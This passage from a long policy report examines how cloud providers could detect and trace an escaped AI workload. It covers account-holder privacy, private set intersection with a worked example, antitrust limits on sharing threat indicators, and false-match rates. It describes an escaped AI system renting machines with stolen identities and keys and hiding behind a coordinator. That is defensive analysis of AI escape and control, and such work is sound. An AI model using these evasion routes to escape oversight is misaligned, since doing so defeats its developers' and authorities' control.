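An escaped system might also rent machines with a real person's stolen passport details. A warning about the account holder would then spread the victim's name among providers as a suspect. The sender could label the identity as possibly stolen, but it might not suspect the theft when it sent the warning. Addresses and keys avoid most of this danger because they point to machines.

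When an AI system takes over someone's account, information about that person can become part of the evidence. The Organization 1 account that OpenAI's models used in July 2026 was a good indicator, but its owner may have had nothing to do with the attack.

Providers will rarely know at the start whether a human is running a workload, since an AI system and a careful criminal can both hide behind a prepaid card and an invented company. They would have to give every tenant the privacy owed to a person until they learned otherwise. Even if the workload were proven to have no human operator, Cloud B would still not be allowed to publish the firm's files or share the names of the firm's clients.

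## Comparing customer data without revealing it

Much of the legal risk in sharing names, phone numbers and traffic records would disappear if two providers could learn only which entries their lists have in common. Cryptographers have fast methods for this, but many companies use a simpler one that protects very little.

### Why hashing a list protects little

Cloud B could compute a cryptographic hash of each address on its list and send Cloud C only the hashes. Cloud C would then hash its own addresses and look for matches. Lecture notes from Aarhus University describe this exchange as common but insecure.

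Cloud C can hash every possible address and see which code matches, even though nobody can run a good hash function backwards. IPv4, the older and still common address format, uses 32 bits, so there are only 2³², or about 4.3 billion, addresses. *Measurement of eDonkey Activity with Distributed Honeypots* (2009) pointed out that anyone could hash them all and build a reverse dictionary.

Hashed phone numbers are no safer. In *Contact Discovery in Mobile Messengers*, Hagen, Weinert and colleagues calculated that people could register about 118 billion mobile numbers worldwide. An ordinary graphics card hashed all of them in under 150 seconds. At that speed, it would hash every IPv4 address in less than six seconds.

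Email addresses vary more, but people choose predictable ones. Reardon, Egelman and colleagues (2026) obtained more than six million hashed email addresses from data brokers for *Anonymity, Consent, And Other Noble Lies*. They identified 88 percent by hashing 1.7 billion addresses from data breaches, and 97 percent after adding password-guessing techniques. The FTC, the US consumer regulator, has warned since 2012 that hashing does not make such data anonymous. It alleged that the counseling service BetterHelp sent hashed email addresses to Facebook knowing that Facebook would undo the hashing.

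If both companies add the same secret value to each entry before hashing it, outsiders can no longer build the dictionary, but the two companies still can. Hashing does protect long random strings, such as the credentials stolen from Hugging Face, because nobody can try every possible string, but a hostname like OpenAI's is easier to guess.

### Private set intersection in small numbers

Private set intersection solves this problem by giving each company a secret that the other never learns. *Unbalanced Private Set Intersection from Client-Independent Relaxed Oblivious PRF* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) traces the simplest version to the 1980s. That version uses the mathematics of Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret over a public line.

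Suppose Cloud B has two addresses from its investigation, the coordinator's and the one the operator used to order the GPUs. Cloud C has three addresses that its tenants have contacted. Both companies use the same public hash function, which turns each address into a number. After every calculation, they divide by 47 and keep the remainder. Cloud B's secret exponent is 3, and Cloud C's is 5.

1. Cloud B raises each of its numbers to the power 3 and sends the results.
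2. Cloud C raises those results to the power 5 and returns them in the same order.
3. Cloud C also raises its own numbers to the power 5, shuffles them and sends them.
4. Cloud B raises Cloud C's numbers to the power 3 and compares the two finished lists.

| Address | Whose list | After hashing | After the owner's secret power | After both powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Cloud B | 2 | 8 | **9** |
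| Used to order the GPUs | Cloud B | 7 | 14 | 3 |
| Coordinator | Cloud C | 2 | 32 | **9** |
| An online shop | Cloud C | 17 | 34 | 12 |
| A weather service | Cloud C | 18 | 27 | 37 |

The number 9 appears in both finished lists. Since it came back in first place, Cloud B knows that it stands for the coordinator. The method works because the order of the powers makes no difference. If *H*(*x*) is the hashed entry, *b* and *c* are the secret powers and *p* is the number they divide by, then:

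(*H*(*x*)ᵇ)ᶜ = (*H*(*x*)ᶜ)ᵇ (mod *p*)

Cloud B learns which of its entries matched and how many entries Cloud C has. Cloud C learns only that Cloud B has two entries. It doesn't find out whether either matched unless Cloud B tells it. Cloud C can still hash every address in the world, but it doesn't know the power Cloud B applied, so it has nothing to compare with the 8 and the 14.

With numbers this small, Cloud C could find Cloud B's power by trying every possible one. Real systems prevent this by using points on an elliptic curve, a kind of equation with a very large number of solutions. As *Bifrost* (2026) explains, each company multiplies points by a secret number, and nobody knows a practical way to solve the discrete logarithm problem, which means recovering the secret number from the result.

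*A Note on Cryptographic Algorithms for Private Data Analysis in Contact Tracing* (2020) states that the method's security rests on a slightly stronger assumption, decisional Diffie-Hellman. Under this assumption, even if Cloud C in the example correctly guessed which address the 8 stood for, it could not use that to test guesses about the 14.

### Speed on lists as long as a provider's logs

The Diffie-Hellman version needs a slow calculation for every entry. Newer methods rely mostly on faster operations such as hashing. *Blazing Fast PSI from Improved OKVS and Subfield VOLE* (2022) describes one of them. In *Faster Than Ever*, Ling, Tang and colleagues (2026) report another that is about 1.5 times faster than the leading methods of that type.

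Those tests mostly used two lists of equal length, but a provider tracing a workload has a few indicators to compare with a very long log, which suits "unbalanced" protocols. In Wang and colleagues' version, the company with the long list encodes it in advance, sends the encoded copy to the other company, and can reuse the work for later queries. *Labeled Private Set Intersection From Distributed Point Function* describes a protocol that also returns a short note with each match, which could hold a case number.

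| Source | Lists compared | Time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues, on Diffie-Hellman versions | About 1 million entries each | Tens of seconds | Not given |
| *Blazing Fast PSI from Improved OKVS and Subfield VOLE* | About 1 million entries each | 0.37 seconds | About 25 MB |
| Wang and colleagues | 4,096 entries and 268 million | 0.55 seconds after preparation | About 0.65 MB after preparation |
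| *Labeled Private Set Intersection From Distributed Point Function* | 1 entry and 17 million | 1.19 seconds | Not given |

Preparation is a large part of the work in Wang and colleagues' method. At the error rate they chose, the encoded copy needs at least 29 bits per entry, or about a gigabyte for 268 million entries. Sending it over their 100-megabit-per-second connection would take about 80 seconds, and encoding it takes more time.

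A list of 268 million entries is realistic for a large cloud. Because providers reassign addresses, each entry should combine an address with the hour of contact. If Cloud C's tenants contact 10 million different addresses each hour, one day of records contains 240 million entries. Cloud C would have to keep adding new hours to the encoded copy, which an extended version of Wang and colleagues' protocol allows.

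The simple Diffie-Hellman version would be slow at this scale. *DP-PSI* (2022) tested a version on lists of up to 268 million entries and found that the running time grew roughly in proportion to their length. If a million entries take 30 seconds, 268 million would take more than two hours.

### Who uses it, and trials on threat data

*Towards Scalable Fuzzy PSI via Efficient Fuzzy Matching* (2026) lists two successful uses of private set intersection: checking whether a password has leaked, and finding which of a person's contacts use a messaging app. The second use may be rare. Hagen and colleagues surveyed 11 messaging apps in 2022 and found that nearly all uploaded contacts openly or as hashes. Signal compared them inside protected hardware. The researchers judged private set intersection too slow for phone apps with billions of users. That setting is harder than a comparison between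 two cloud companies with large servers.

Researchers have proposed using the method for threat data since at least 2014, when *Privacy-Friendly Collaboration for Cyber Threat Mitigation* considered several versions. One version reveals only how many entries two lists have in common. Two providers could use it to decide whether a fuller comparison was worth the legal work.

The most realistic trial is in *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025), which used network logs from Canadian universities and research institutions. Their internet provider, CANARIE, looks for outside addresses that connect to at least three institutions within a set period, a sign of a coordinated attack. The institutions currently send CANARIE their logs in readable form. The paper tested a way to find the same addresses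 without revealing the others.

In this method, each address has a secret parabola that starts at zero. For each address it has seen, an institution sends a central computer one point on that address's parabola. Any two points fit some parabola that starts at zero, so two institutions' points reveal nothing. Three points almost never fit one unless they come from the same address. When the central computer finds three that fit, it reports to the institutions which of their entries matched, without learning the address.

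Arpaci and colleagues ran the method on a week of logs from 54 institutions, recorded in November 2023. An average hour involved 33 institutions, and the longest list had about 144,000 addresses. The central computer, a server with 80 processor cores, took 170 seconds on average and 438 at most. The institutions also need time to prepare their points, and in some tests this took longer than the matching.

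The method could find a hidden workload before anyone had an indicator, but it would work less well on cloud traffic than on university traffic. An outside address that contacts three universities is unusual, whereas tenants at every cloud exchange traffic with the same search engines, software libraries and payment services. The providers would first have to remove thousands of popular addresses, and they could easily remove a public service that the workload used for its messages.

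Threat data also needs to be in a consistent form before software can match it. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022) describes a prototype that analyzes threat reports from several organizations without revealing any organization's reports to the others. Analysts had typed in by hand the fields that best indicated how serious a threat was, which made automation impractical.

### Invented entries and near matches

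Private set intersection hides the entries that do not match, but it does not verify that the entries are genuine. Cloud C could submit the email addresses of a million businesses and learn which of them are Cloud B's customers, which would be valuable to its sales staff. Arpaci and colleagues note that this weakness remains even in protocols designed for "malicious" participants, who may break the rules. Protocols for "semi-honest" participants assume that everyone follows the steps but studies whatever they receive.

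Such guessing has worked on a large scale against messaging apps. Hagen and colleagues checked every US mobile number against Signal in a few weeks, using one laptop and very little money. *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (2025) describes how researchers identified three billion WhatsApp accounts by the same general method.

A company can also cheat by leaving entries out. If Cloud C wanted to keep a paying customer, it could remove the coordinator's address from its list and truthfully report that the software had found no match.

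The simplest remedy for invented entries is to limit queries. If each provider could ask about 100 entries a day, testing a million businesses would take 27 years, while an honest provider with five indicators would not be delayed. The limit works only if the software counts entries correctly. *Revisiting OKVS-based OPRF and PSI* found a flaw in the security proof of a leading type of protocol. As a result, a cheating participant can test more entries than the protocol's designers claimed.

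Signed lists make cheating easier to prove later. *Authenticated Private Set Intersection* (2025) proposes using a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all the entries in pairs until one short code represents the whole list. A company that signs this code before a comparison cannot secretly change its list afterward, and an auditor can check the list against the company's logs. Computing the code should take minutes at most, even for hundreds of millions of entries. But a company can still sign a list that contains invented entries, so somebody else would have to approve each indicator, which could add an hour or more in an emergency.

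Protecting against participants who break the protocol's rules takes more computing time. In tests with four to ten parties, the protocol in *Multi-Party Private Set Intersection from Intersection-Gated Oblivious Pseudorandom Function* (2026) took about three times as long with this protection as without it. Wang and colleagues report that one earlier unbalanced protocol with this protection sent 63 MB to check 1,024 entries, while theirs, which lacks it, sends less than 1 MB. *JAGUAR* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a more efficient protocol with this protection for a server that answers many clients.

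A neutral third party can save time if the companies trust it. In Arpaci and colleagues' tests, institutions prepared their points about ten times faster when they could assume that whoever ran the central computer would not conspire with any of them. A center that received the lists in readable form could compare them faster still and question odd entries, but it would hold the central store of customer data that critics of sharing fear. Protected hardware like Signal's is a compromise. It compares readable data at close to normal speed while hiding the data from the machine's owner, but the companies would have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

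Near matches remain difficult to find because private comparison, like comparing cryptographic hashes, finds only identical entries. Cryptographers are developing "fuzzy" versions, but according to *Fuzzy PSI from Symmetric Primitives with Exact Logarithmic Dependence on Distance Threshold* (2026), these are still at an early stage and too inefficient for most practical use. Companies can sometimes avoid the problem by rounding. For example, if both companies record only the hour and also check the hours on either side, a difference of a few seconds between their clocks does not matter.

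### Whether it helps in an emergency

In the three-cloud example, Cloud B has about five indicators. It can send the most useful one, the coordinator's address, openly at little risk to innocent customers. A private comparison would only delay sharing the address, because Cloud C's analysts need it to find out which tenant contacted the coordinator, and why.

Open sending also lets Cloud C's analysts use their judgment. They can search incomplete records, notice a second suspicious address in the same range, or point out that the coordinator's address belongs to a popular proxy service. A private comparison would show only whether there was a match, and only among records that Cloud C had already put in the agreed form.

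Speed is a lesser objection to private comparison. If Cloud C had encoded its list in advance, the comparison would add a minute or two to a trace that takes a practiced team more than two hours. Otherwise, Cloud C would have to collect and format its records first, which could take longer than searching them for five addresses.

Private set intersection is more useful when Cloud B does not trust every provider it needs to ask. If Cloud B sent the coordinator's address to 20 providers, one of them might warn the operator. With this method, Cloud B could find out which providers had a match and share the address only with them, although a provider protecting the operator could still hide its match.

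Private comparison could also speed up approval for sensitive indicators, such as a phone number that may belong to a victim of identity theft. Lawyers who would not let Cloud B send that number to 20 competitors might approve a private comparison in advance, which would save most of the hour that even a practiced team needs to decide. They would still have to consider whether the coded number counts as personal data.

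Short lists can be sensitive too. *Compact and Malicious Private Set Intersection for Small Sets*, by Rosulek and Trieu, describes a protocol for lists of 500 entries or fewer that also protects against participants who break the rules. OpenAI and Hugging Face could have used a similar protocol to compare lists when they spoke on July 17, 2026, without first deciding which of them was the victim.

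Private set intersection works best for routine comparisons, where the lists are long, most entries concern innocent people and nobody needs an answer within the hour. For example, providers could compare once a week the phone numbers and payment details of accounts they had closed for fraud. They might then notice a workload's operator who had reused a phone number at two clouds before either company had raised an alarm.

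## Competition law when rivals exchange information

If cloud providers regularly compared data about customers they had cut off, staff at competing companies would be in steady contact about whom they serve. Competition authorities watch such contact closely, because companies that discuss customers can also agree on prices or divide the market. Exchanging threat indicators is probably lawful in both the United States and the EU if each company decides for itself what to do about a tenant, but an agreement to cut the tenant off is much riskier.

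### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law since 1890, bans agreements between separate businesses that restrain trade. Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court decided in 1911 that the ban covers only unreasonable restraints. The Justice Department can prosecute the worst violations as crimes, with fines of up to $100 million for a company and prison terms of up to ten years for an individual. Customers and competitors can also sue for three times their losses.

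Some agreements, such as fixing prices, do harm so reliably that courts condemn them "per se", without asking about their purpose or effects. Courts judge most others by the rule of reason, which compares competition under the agreement with competition without it. The plaintiff must show that the agreement probably harms competition, for example by raising prices or lowering quality. The companies can answer that it also helps competition. The plaintiff can then try to show that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit, or that the harm outweighs the benefit.

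One risk of a tracing scheme is that cloud providers might exchange commercially sensitive information. If Cloud B told Cloud A that it had no GPUs free until March, Cloud A could raise its prices without worrying that customers would leave. A court can find such an exchange unlawful even if the companies never agreed on a price. Cloud B could, however, share the coordinator's address without revealing anything about its business.

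The other risk is a group boycott, in which competitors jointly refuse to serve a customer. A company acting alone may turn away almost any customer, but when competitors agree to do so, the customer may have nowhere else to go. A court may apply the per se rule if the companies together control something the customer needs to compete, as the three largest clouds arguably do.

### Why a warning is safer than an agreement

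The Supreme Court ruled on a similar exchange of warnings in 1925. Cement makers had promised builders a fixed price for the cement a particular job required, and when the market price rose, some builders cheated by ordering more than the job needed. The makers' association investigated suspicious orders and told its members what it found. It also circulated the names of customers who were late in paying. The Court found this lawful because the information helped members avoid fraud and they had not agreed on how to treat the named customers.

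The Court was much stricter in 1941 with dress designers who had agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The designers argued that the copying was illegal, but the Court held that this would not justify a boycott. In 1961 it allowed a suit by the maker of a gas burner that had failed to get an industry association's seal of approval, even though the association claimed to test for safety. The maker said that gas companies had then refused to supply gas for its burners.

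Suppose Cloud B sends Cloud A the coordinator's address, the times of contact and a note that somebody started the workload with a stolen key. Cloud A investigates its tenant and closes the account under its own terms of service. The two companies have exchanged facts, as the cement makers did. If the providers had agreed beforehand that all of them would cut off any tenant one of them named, they would be closer to the dress designers, even if nearly every tenant they named was guilty.

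Careful wording may not be enough, because a court can infer an agreement from what companies do. If every member closed every named account within minutes, a judge might suspect that they had agreed to do so. Each member should therefore record its own reasons for each decision, and these records will be more convincing if they include tenants it investigated and kept. Lantern's members already decide each case under their own rules.

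A lawsuit can end a joint program before any court rules on the case. In August 2024 the social media company X sued a group of advertisers, alleging that their common standards about where to advertise were a cover for a boycott. The trade body that ran the standards program closed it within days.

Shutting down all the parts of a workload in the same minute is legally riskier, since the companies have to agree on a time. They could reduce the risk by separately deciding to close their tenants' accounts before discussing when to do it. A common time seems unlikely to harm competition if none of them would have kept the tenant anyway. A court order would be safer still, and Microsoft has repeatedly obtained such orders against networks of hijacked machines. But getting one takes time, so it would suit a workload that seems likely to stay where it is.

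### Why safety is a weak defense

Companies accused of a boycott might answer that the workload was dangerous. *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) limits that defense. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to poor work and unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that the rule of reason is about an agreement's effect on competition, and that companies can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Engineers who wanted an exception for their profession had to ask Congress for it.

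Courts can still consider safety when it helps a market work. In a 1988 case about fire safety rules, the Court accepted that private safety standards can benefit competition if experts judge products on their merits and the procedure keeps companies with a financial stake from biasing the result. The procedure failed in that case because makers of steel tubing for electrical wires had recruited 230 people to join a fire safety association and vote against allowing plastic tubing.

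An agreement among cloud providers not to host AI models they considered too dangerous would resemble the engineers' code. The providers would be withholding a service customers wanted because they disapproved of what competition would supply. Providers don't need to cite danger to justify exchanging indicators about a stolen key, because they do not compete for the business of thieves. The difficult case is an anonymous customer who pays honestly to run a public model. A provider that dislikes the customer can refuse it independently, but providers that agree to refuse it could not justify the agreement by the danger alone.

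### How the US government has reassured companies

In October 2000, the Justice Department reviewed a plan by the Electric Power Research Institute, a nonprofit research body, for energy companies to exchange cybersecurity information. Companies can ask the department whether it would sue over a plan, and it answers in a business review letter. The companies wanted to exchange security advice and reports of weaknesses in particular products, and might later add real-time attack data.

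The letter from the Department of Justice (2000) describes the limits that participants in an energy-industry program promised to observe. They would exchange only information about physical security or cybersecurity. They would not discuss prices, capacity or future plans, or recommend for or against any supplier's products. Each company would decide for itself what to buy. The program would be open to every firm directly involved in producing or delivering energy. On those terms, the department had no present intention of suing, and it thought the exchange might even help competition by making security cheaper. It kept the right to act later if the program harmed competition.

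The power companies exchanged data about attackers and equipment, while cloud providers would exchange data that leads to one another's customers. The reports of product weaknesses are a closer comparison because they could lead a supplier to lose business. The companies addressed that risk by sharing the facts without making recommendations, and a tracing scheme could do the same.

In April 2014, some companies' lawyers were still advising them not to share threat data with competitors. The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission issued the *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* to correct this. They said they would apply the rule of reason and consider why companies were sharing, what they shared and whether it could harm competition. They gave file hashes, malicious web addresses and the source addresses of attacks as examples of technical data,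 which is very different from prices or business plans. The FTC's chairwoman at the time said that antitrust law was not an obstacle to legitimate sharing.

The agencies also warned that the analysis depends heavily on the facts. A footnote cites a 1998 letter about companies cooperating to fix the year 2000 computer bug. The Justice Department said it would be concerned if the companies used the work as cover to exchange prices or to agree not to deal with certain suppliers. An agreement by cloud providers to stop dealing with a tenant would raise the same concern.

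Congress then wrote the agencies' position into law. Under the antitrust clause of the 2015 Act, which Justia's *2020 US Code* (2020) reproduces, private companies do not break antitrust law by exchanging threat indicators or helping one another against a threat. This protects them from private suits as well, which a policy statement cannot do. But exceptions elsewhere in the Act include price-fixing, boycotts, and exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or plans for future competition. So even while the Act is in force, it does not protect an agreement to cut off a tenant.

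The Act probably does not cover exchanges of indicators about an AI system that pays its bills and attacks nobody, so providers would have to rely on the rule of reason. The agencies' reasoning from 2014 would still help them, because an address is technical information whether or not the machine behind it is attacking anyone.

In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, from which the 2014 statement had taken its method. In those guidelines the agencies had also promised that they would normally not challenge a collaboration whose members together held no more than 20 percent of the market. A scheme that included the three largest clouds would not have qualified, because together they hold about 60 percent.

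Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that the agencies have asked for public comments on replacement guidelines. The agencies had issued no guidance on AI security by the summer of 2026, and antitrust experts were still asking for it in November.

### The same questions in the EU

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and "concerted practices" that have the object or effect of restricting competition. A concerted practice is coordination that falls short of an agreement. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. An agreement may be exempt from the ban if the companies prove that it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place.

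The Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, revised in 2023, include a chapter on exchanging information. Prices, costs, capacity, customers and future plans are commercially sensitive, and disclosing such information even once can violate competition law. EU law presumes that a company which receives it from a competitor and stays in the market uses it. The company can avoid that presumption by objecting openly or by telling the authorities. The guidelines suggest having the data handled by an independent third party or by a small team kept apart from the company's sales operations. A center that passed threat indicators between cloud providers could serve as the independent third party.

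In *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), the EU's Court of Justice decided a case much like the American one about cement. Spanish banks used a shared register to check whether loan applicants had failed to repay earlier loans. The court held that such a register does not in principle restrict competition if the market is not highly concentrated, the register does not reveal which bank made each loan, and every bank can use it on equal terms.

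Cloud providers might have trouble with the first two. Hiding the sender's name does little when only a few companies could have sent the warning. As for concentration, economists often measure it by adding the squares of the companies' market shares. By industry estimates, AWS, Microsoft and Google have about 30, 20 and 13 percent of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure:

30² + 20² + 13² = 900 + 400 + 169 = 1,469

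Smaller companies add little to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated when the index is above 1,800. The worldwide market falls below that level, but a national market might not. Britain's competition authority found in 2025 that AWS and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of spending there, and those two shares alone give an index of at least 1,800.

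The EU court has also ruled on companies that jointly cut off a customer they considered to be operating illegally. Three Slovak banks agreed to close the accounts of Akcenta, a Czech currency dealer that competed with them, and not to open new ones. One of the banks argued that Akcenta was operating in Slovakia without a license. The court held in 2013 that this made no difference to whether the agreement broke competition law, because enforcing the licensing rules was a job for public authorities. Cloud providers that also build AI models would be in a similar position if they jointly cut off a rival developer for breaking an AI law.

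NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, encourages information sharing but does not exempt it from Article 101. Its preamble acknowledges that uncertainty about competition law has discouraged such sharing.

### The 2026 dispute over slowing AI development

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow their progress together for safety. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Amodei foresaw an antitrust problem and suggested that the US government mediate talks between the companies, or at least enable them.

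Four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued in federal court in California on September 18, seeking to represent every paying subscriber in the country. They argue that the public statements amounted to an illegal agreement to "pace the frontier", a phrase quoted in Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They say slower progress makes a subscription worth less than it would have been under competition.

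The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. The subscribers will have to prove that the companies agreed on something, and four executives praising the same idea in public is weak evidence of an agreement. Private talks could be stronger evidence. Three days before the suit, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks.

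AI companies have described their antitrust needs differently. Lehane said that OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that the companies want to protect themselves from newer competitors.

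FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson has similar doubts, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. He questioned the sincerity of companies that request safety regulation while also seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves. Outside the government, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, though they also propose a way to structure safety talks.

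The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a group of antitrust experts and published their unsigned answers in November as *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One noted that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that harm competition. Another doubted that, after the engineers' case, judges may weigh safety against lost competition at all. At least one was willing to consider an exemption. The Chamber does not give the number of experts, so the answers are better evidence of the range of opinion than of how common each view is.

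### What the dispute means for threat indicators

The experts were asked about slowing or coordinating the release of new AI capabilities. Such an agreement gives customers less than competition would, which is the harm the Sherman Act is meant to prevent. A provider that shares a coordinator's address still sells just as many machines as before. Doubts about the legality of a joint slowdown are therefore no reason to think that exchanging indicators is illegal. A ruling that allowed the slowdown also would not permit cloud providers to boycott a tenant.

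Still, antitrust concerns extend to data much like threat indicators. Just Security cites testimony by Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. He said that members had to be cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, the copying of a model through its answers, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. Companies could identify distillation using data such as account details, network addresses and patterns of behavior, which a cloud provider would also use to trace a workload.

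The Just Security article provides the best evidence that antitrust fears slow the exchange of indicators, but it was written by people with an interest in the outcome, who helped develop an exemption and advised on the bill now before Congress. The article concedes that competition and personal rivalry may also keep the companies from cooperating. Distillation is also a harder case than a stolen key, because the person copying a model may be both a paying customer and a competitor, whom the companies might be tempted to jointly refuse to serve. In 2023, with the 2015 Act in force to protect them, cloud security teams exchanged data about the Rapid Reset attacks within weeks.

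Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) in July 2026. The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) describes it as a narrowly tailored safe harbor. The bill would let companies exchange information about several kinds of AI risk without breaking antitrust law, but they would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before agreeing to delay or limit an AI system.

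The bill's list of risks includes an AI system that makes it much harder for its developer, its operator or the authorities to control it or switch it off. The system need not attack anybody, so the bill would fill that gap in the 2015 Act. It would protect any private companies, including cloud providers, but only against antitrust claims, so a tenant could still sue for breach of contract.

The bill's protection for exchanging information excludes boycotts, as the 2015 Act's does. A joint shutdown might instead count as an agreement to limit the "use" of an AI system. The cloud providers would then have to send the notice first, but the bill sets no waiting period, so they could draft it in advance and send it shortly before the shutdown.

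The bill has safeguards. A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and almost entirely for security. Recipients would need internal controls on how staff used the information. The Justice Department could ask a court to stop an exchange that was likely to make the risks worse. However, the bill's exclusions omit customer lists, which the 2015 Act names. Critics who fear that large companies will misuse an exemption could reasonably ask for customer lists to be added to the exclusions.

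The bill's prospects are uncertain. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year. Claims Journal called the chance of any AI proposal passing in 2026 slim. Cloud providers would be unwise to design a tracing scheme that depends on the bill passing.

### What a scheme would have to leave out

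The limits in the 2000 letter and the exceptions in the 2015 Act are similar enough to serve as a basic list. In the three-cloud example, the search would lose nothing by respecting them:

| Leave out | How a competitor could misuse it | What Cloud B can send instead |
|---|---|---|
| Prices and discounts | To match them or raise its own | Nothing; the search does not need them |
| Free or planned GPU capacity | To charge more during a shortage | The type of GPU the workload used |
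| Customer lists | To win customers away or divide them up | Identifiers from one investigation |
| A tenant's usual spending | To pick out valuable customers | A note that the account's use changed suddenly |
| Plans for new products | To avoid competing with them | A description of how the workload operates |
| Advice to refuse a tenant | To organize a boycott | The evidence, and how sure the analysts are |

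Only security staff should receive the indicators, and the companies should keep a log of who opened them. Otherwise a salesperson at Cloud A might learn that the architecture firm had a security problem at Cloud B and offer to take over its business.

Members need to take particular care with hosts outside the scheme, because those hosts are competitors too. If a small host ignores a warning, each member may decide for itself to block traffic from the coordinator's address at that host. An agreement to block the whole host would be far riskier under competition law, because it could put a smaller rival out of business. Members could exchange the addresses of particular machines and let each company decide on any wider block.

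Competition law also affects who may join. A scheme that only the largest clouds could use might put smaller providers at a disadvantage. Both the American energy companies and the Spanish banks offered access on equal terms. However, a smaller group is safer, since a dishonest member could warn the operator. The founders could address both concerns by publishing conditions that any provider could meet, such as trained staff, secure systems and a minimum time for keeping logs. They could also suspend a member for repeatedly failing to answer requests, but not for deciding to keep a tenant.

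The founders could submit rules like these to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. According to Just Security, such reviews often take months, which is too slow for researchers who discover a problem and need to call a competitor that day. A standing scheme would need its rules reviewed only once, before the first emergency. The letter would not stop a private plaintiff from suing, however.

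## False matches and who answers for them

A scheme that complies with competition and privacy law can still lead providers to the wrong tenants. Even a very accurate indicator will point to some wrong tenants if providers search millions of machines for the few hundred running the workload.

### Why most matches can be wrong

Suppose that several clouds together run 10 million machines, 200 of which belong to a large workload. An indicator matches all 200, and wrongly matches one innocent machine in 10,000. The chance that a matching machine belongs to the workload is:

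200 / (200 + 9,999,800 × 0.0001) ≈ 200 / 1,200 ≈ 17%

About 1,000 of the 1,200 matches are false. The providers could act only on machines that also match a second indicator, but how much that helps depends on what caused the false matches.

| Test | Workload machines matched | Innocent machines matched | Share of matches that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 200 | About 1,000 | 83% |
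| A second, independent indicator that is wrong once in 100 | 200 | About 10 | 5% |
| A second, independent indicator that is wrong once in 10,000 | 200 | About 0.1 | 0.05% |
| A second indicator that matches 900 of the same 1,000 innocent machines | 200 | About 900 | 82% |

Two indicators are independent if an innocent machine that matches one is no more likely than other innocent machines to match the second. The last row shows what happens when they aren't. For example, if the operator sends commands through a popular proxy, innocent users of that proxy will match its address, and most will also match the TLS fingerprint of its software. A domain name and the address it resolves to are also one piece of evidence, as are warnings from two providers if one is repeating the other.

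Traffic with the coordinator and acceptance of the operator's login key are a better pair of indicators, because a machine that contacted the coordinator by chance would not normally accept the key. Some servers respond to any key, but at the 0.2 percent rate found in the internet-wide SSH search, only about two of the 1,000 innocent machines would pass the key test, and analysts could screen those out.

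Requiring two indicators also misses more of the workload. If each indicator independently matches 80 percent of the workload's 200 machines, only 128 machines match both. Providers could watch tenants that match one indicator and save stronger action for tenants that match both.

### Innocent addresses on shared lists

In December 2016, the US government gave companies a list of internet addresses linked to Russian hackers. Burlington Electric, a small utility in Vermont, found that one of its laptops had contacted an address on the list. An employee had been checking his Yahoo email, and the same address appeared in ordinary traffic elsewhere in the country. The Washington Post reported that Russians had penetrated the power grid, although the laptop was not connected to it.

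Other mistakes take months to correct. On December 30, 2025, the security company Koi published a report that linked a domain belonging to MeetingTV, a small videoconferencing company, to a Chinese hacking operation. Koi removed the domain on February 12, according to Axios' *Lawsuit accuses AI security company of publishing hallucinated findings* (2026), and explained that the domain had appeared in code it analyzed but had no connection with the hackers. Some security products still labeled the domain malicious in early June.

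MeetingTV is suing Koi and suspects that an AI system invented part of the evidence, but its court filings contain no direct proof. Koi argues that other companies may have blocked MeetingTV for their own reasons, including earlier complaints about it. Cloud B's analysts could easily make a similar mistake if they copied every address from a program on the architecture firm's disks, including the addresses of public services the program merely used.

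### How Microsoft cut off No-IP's customers

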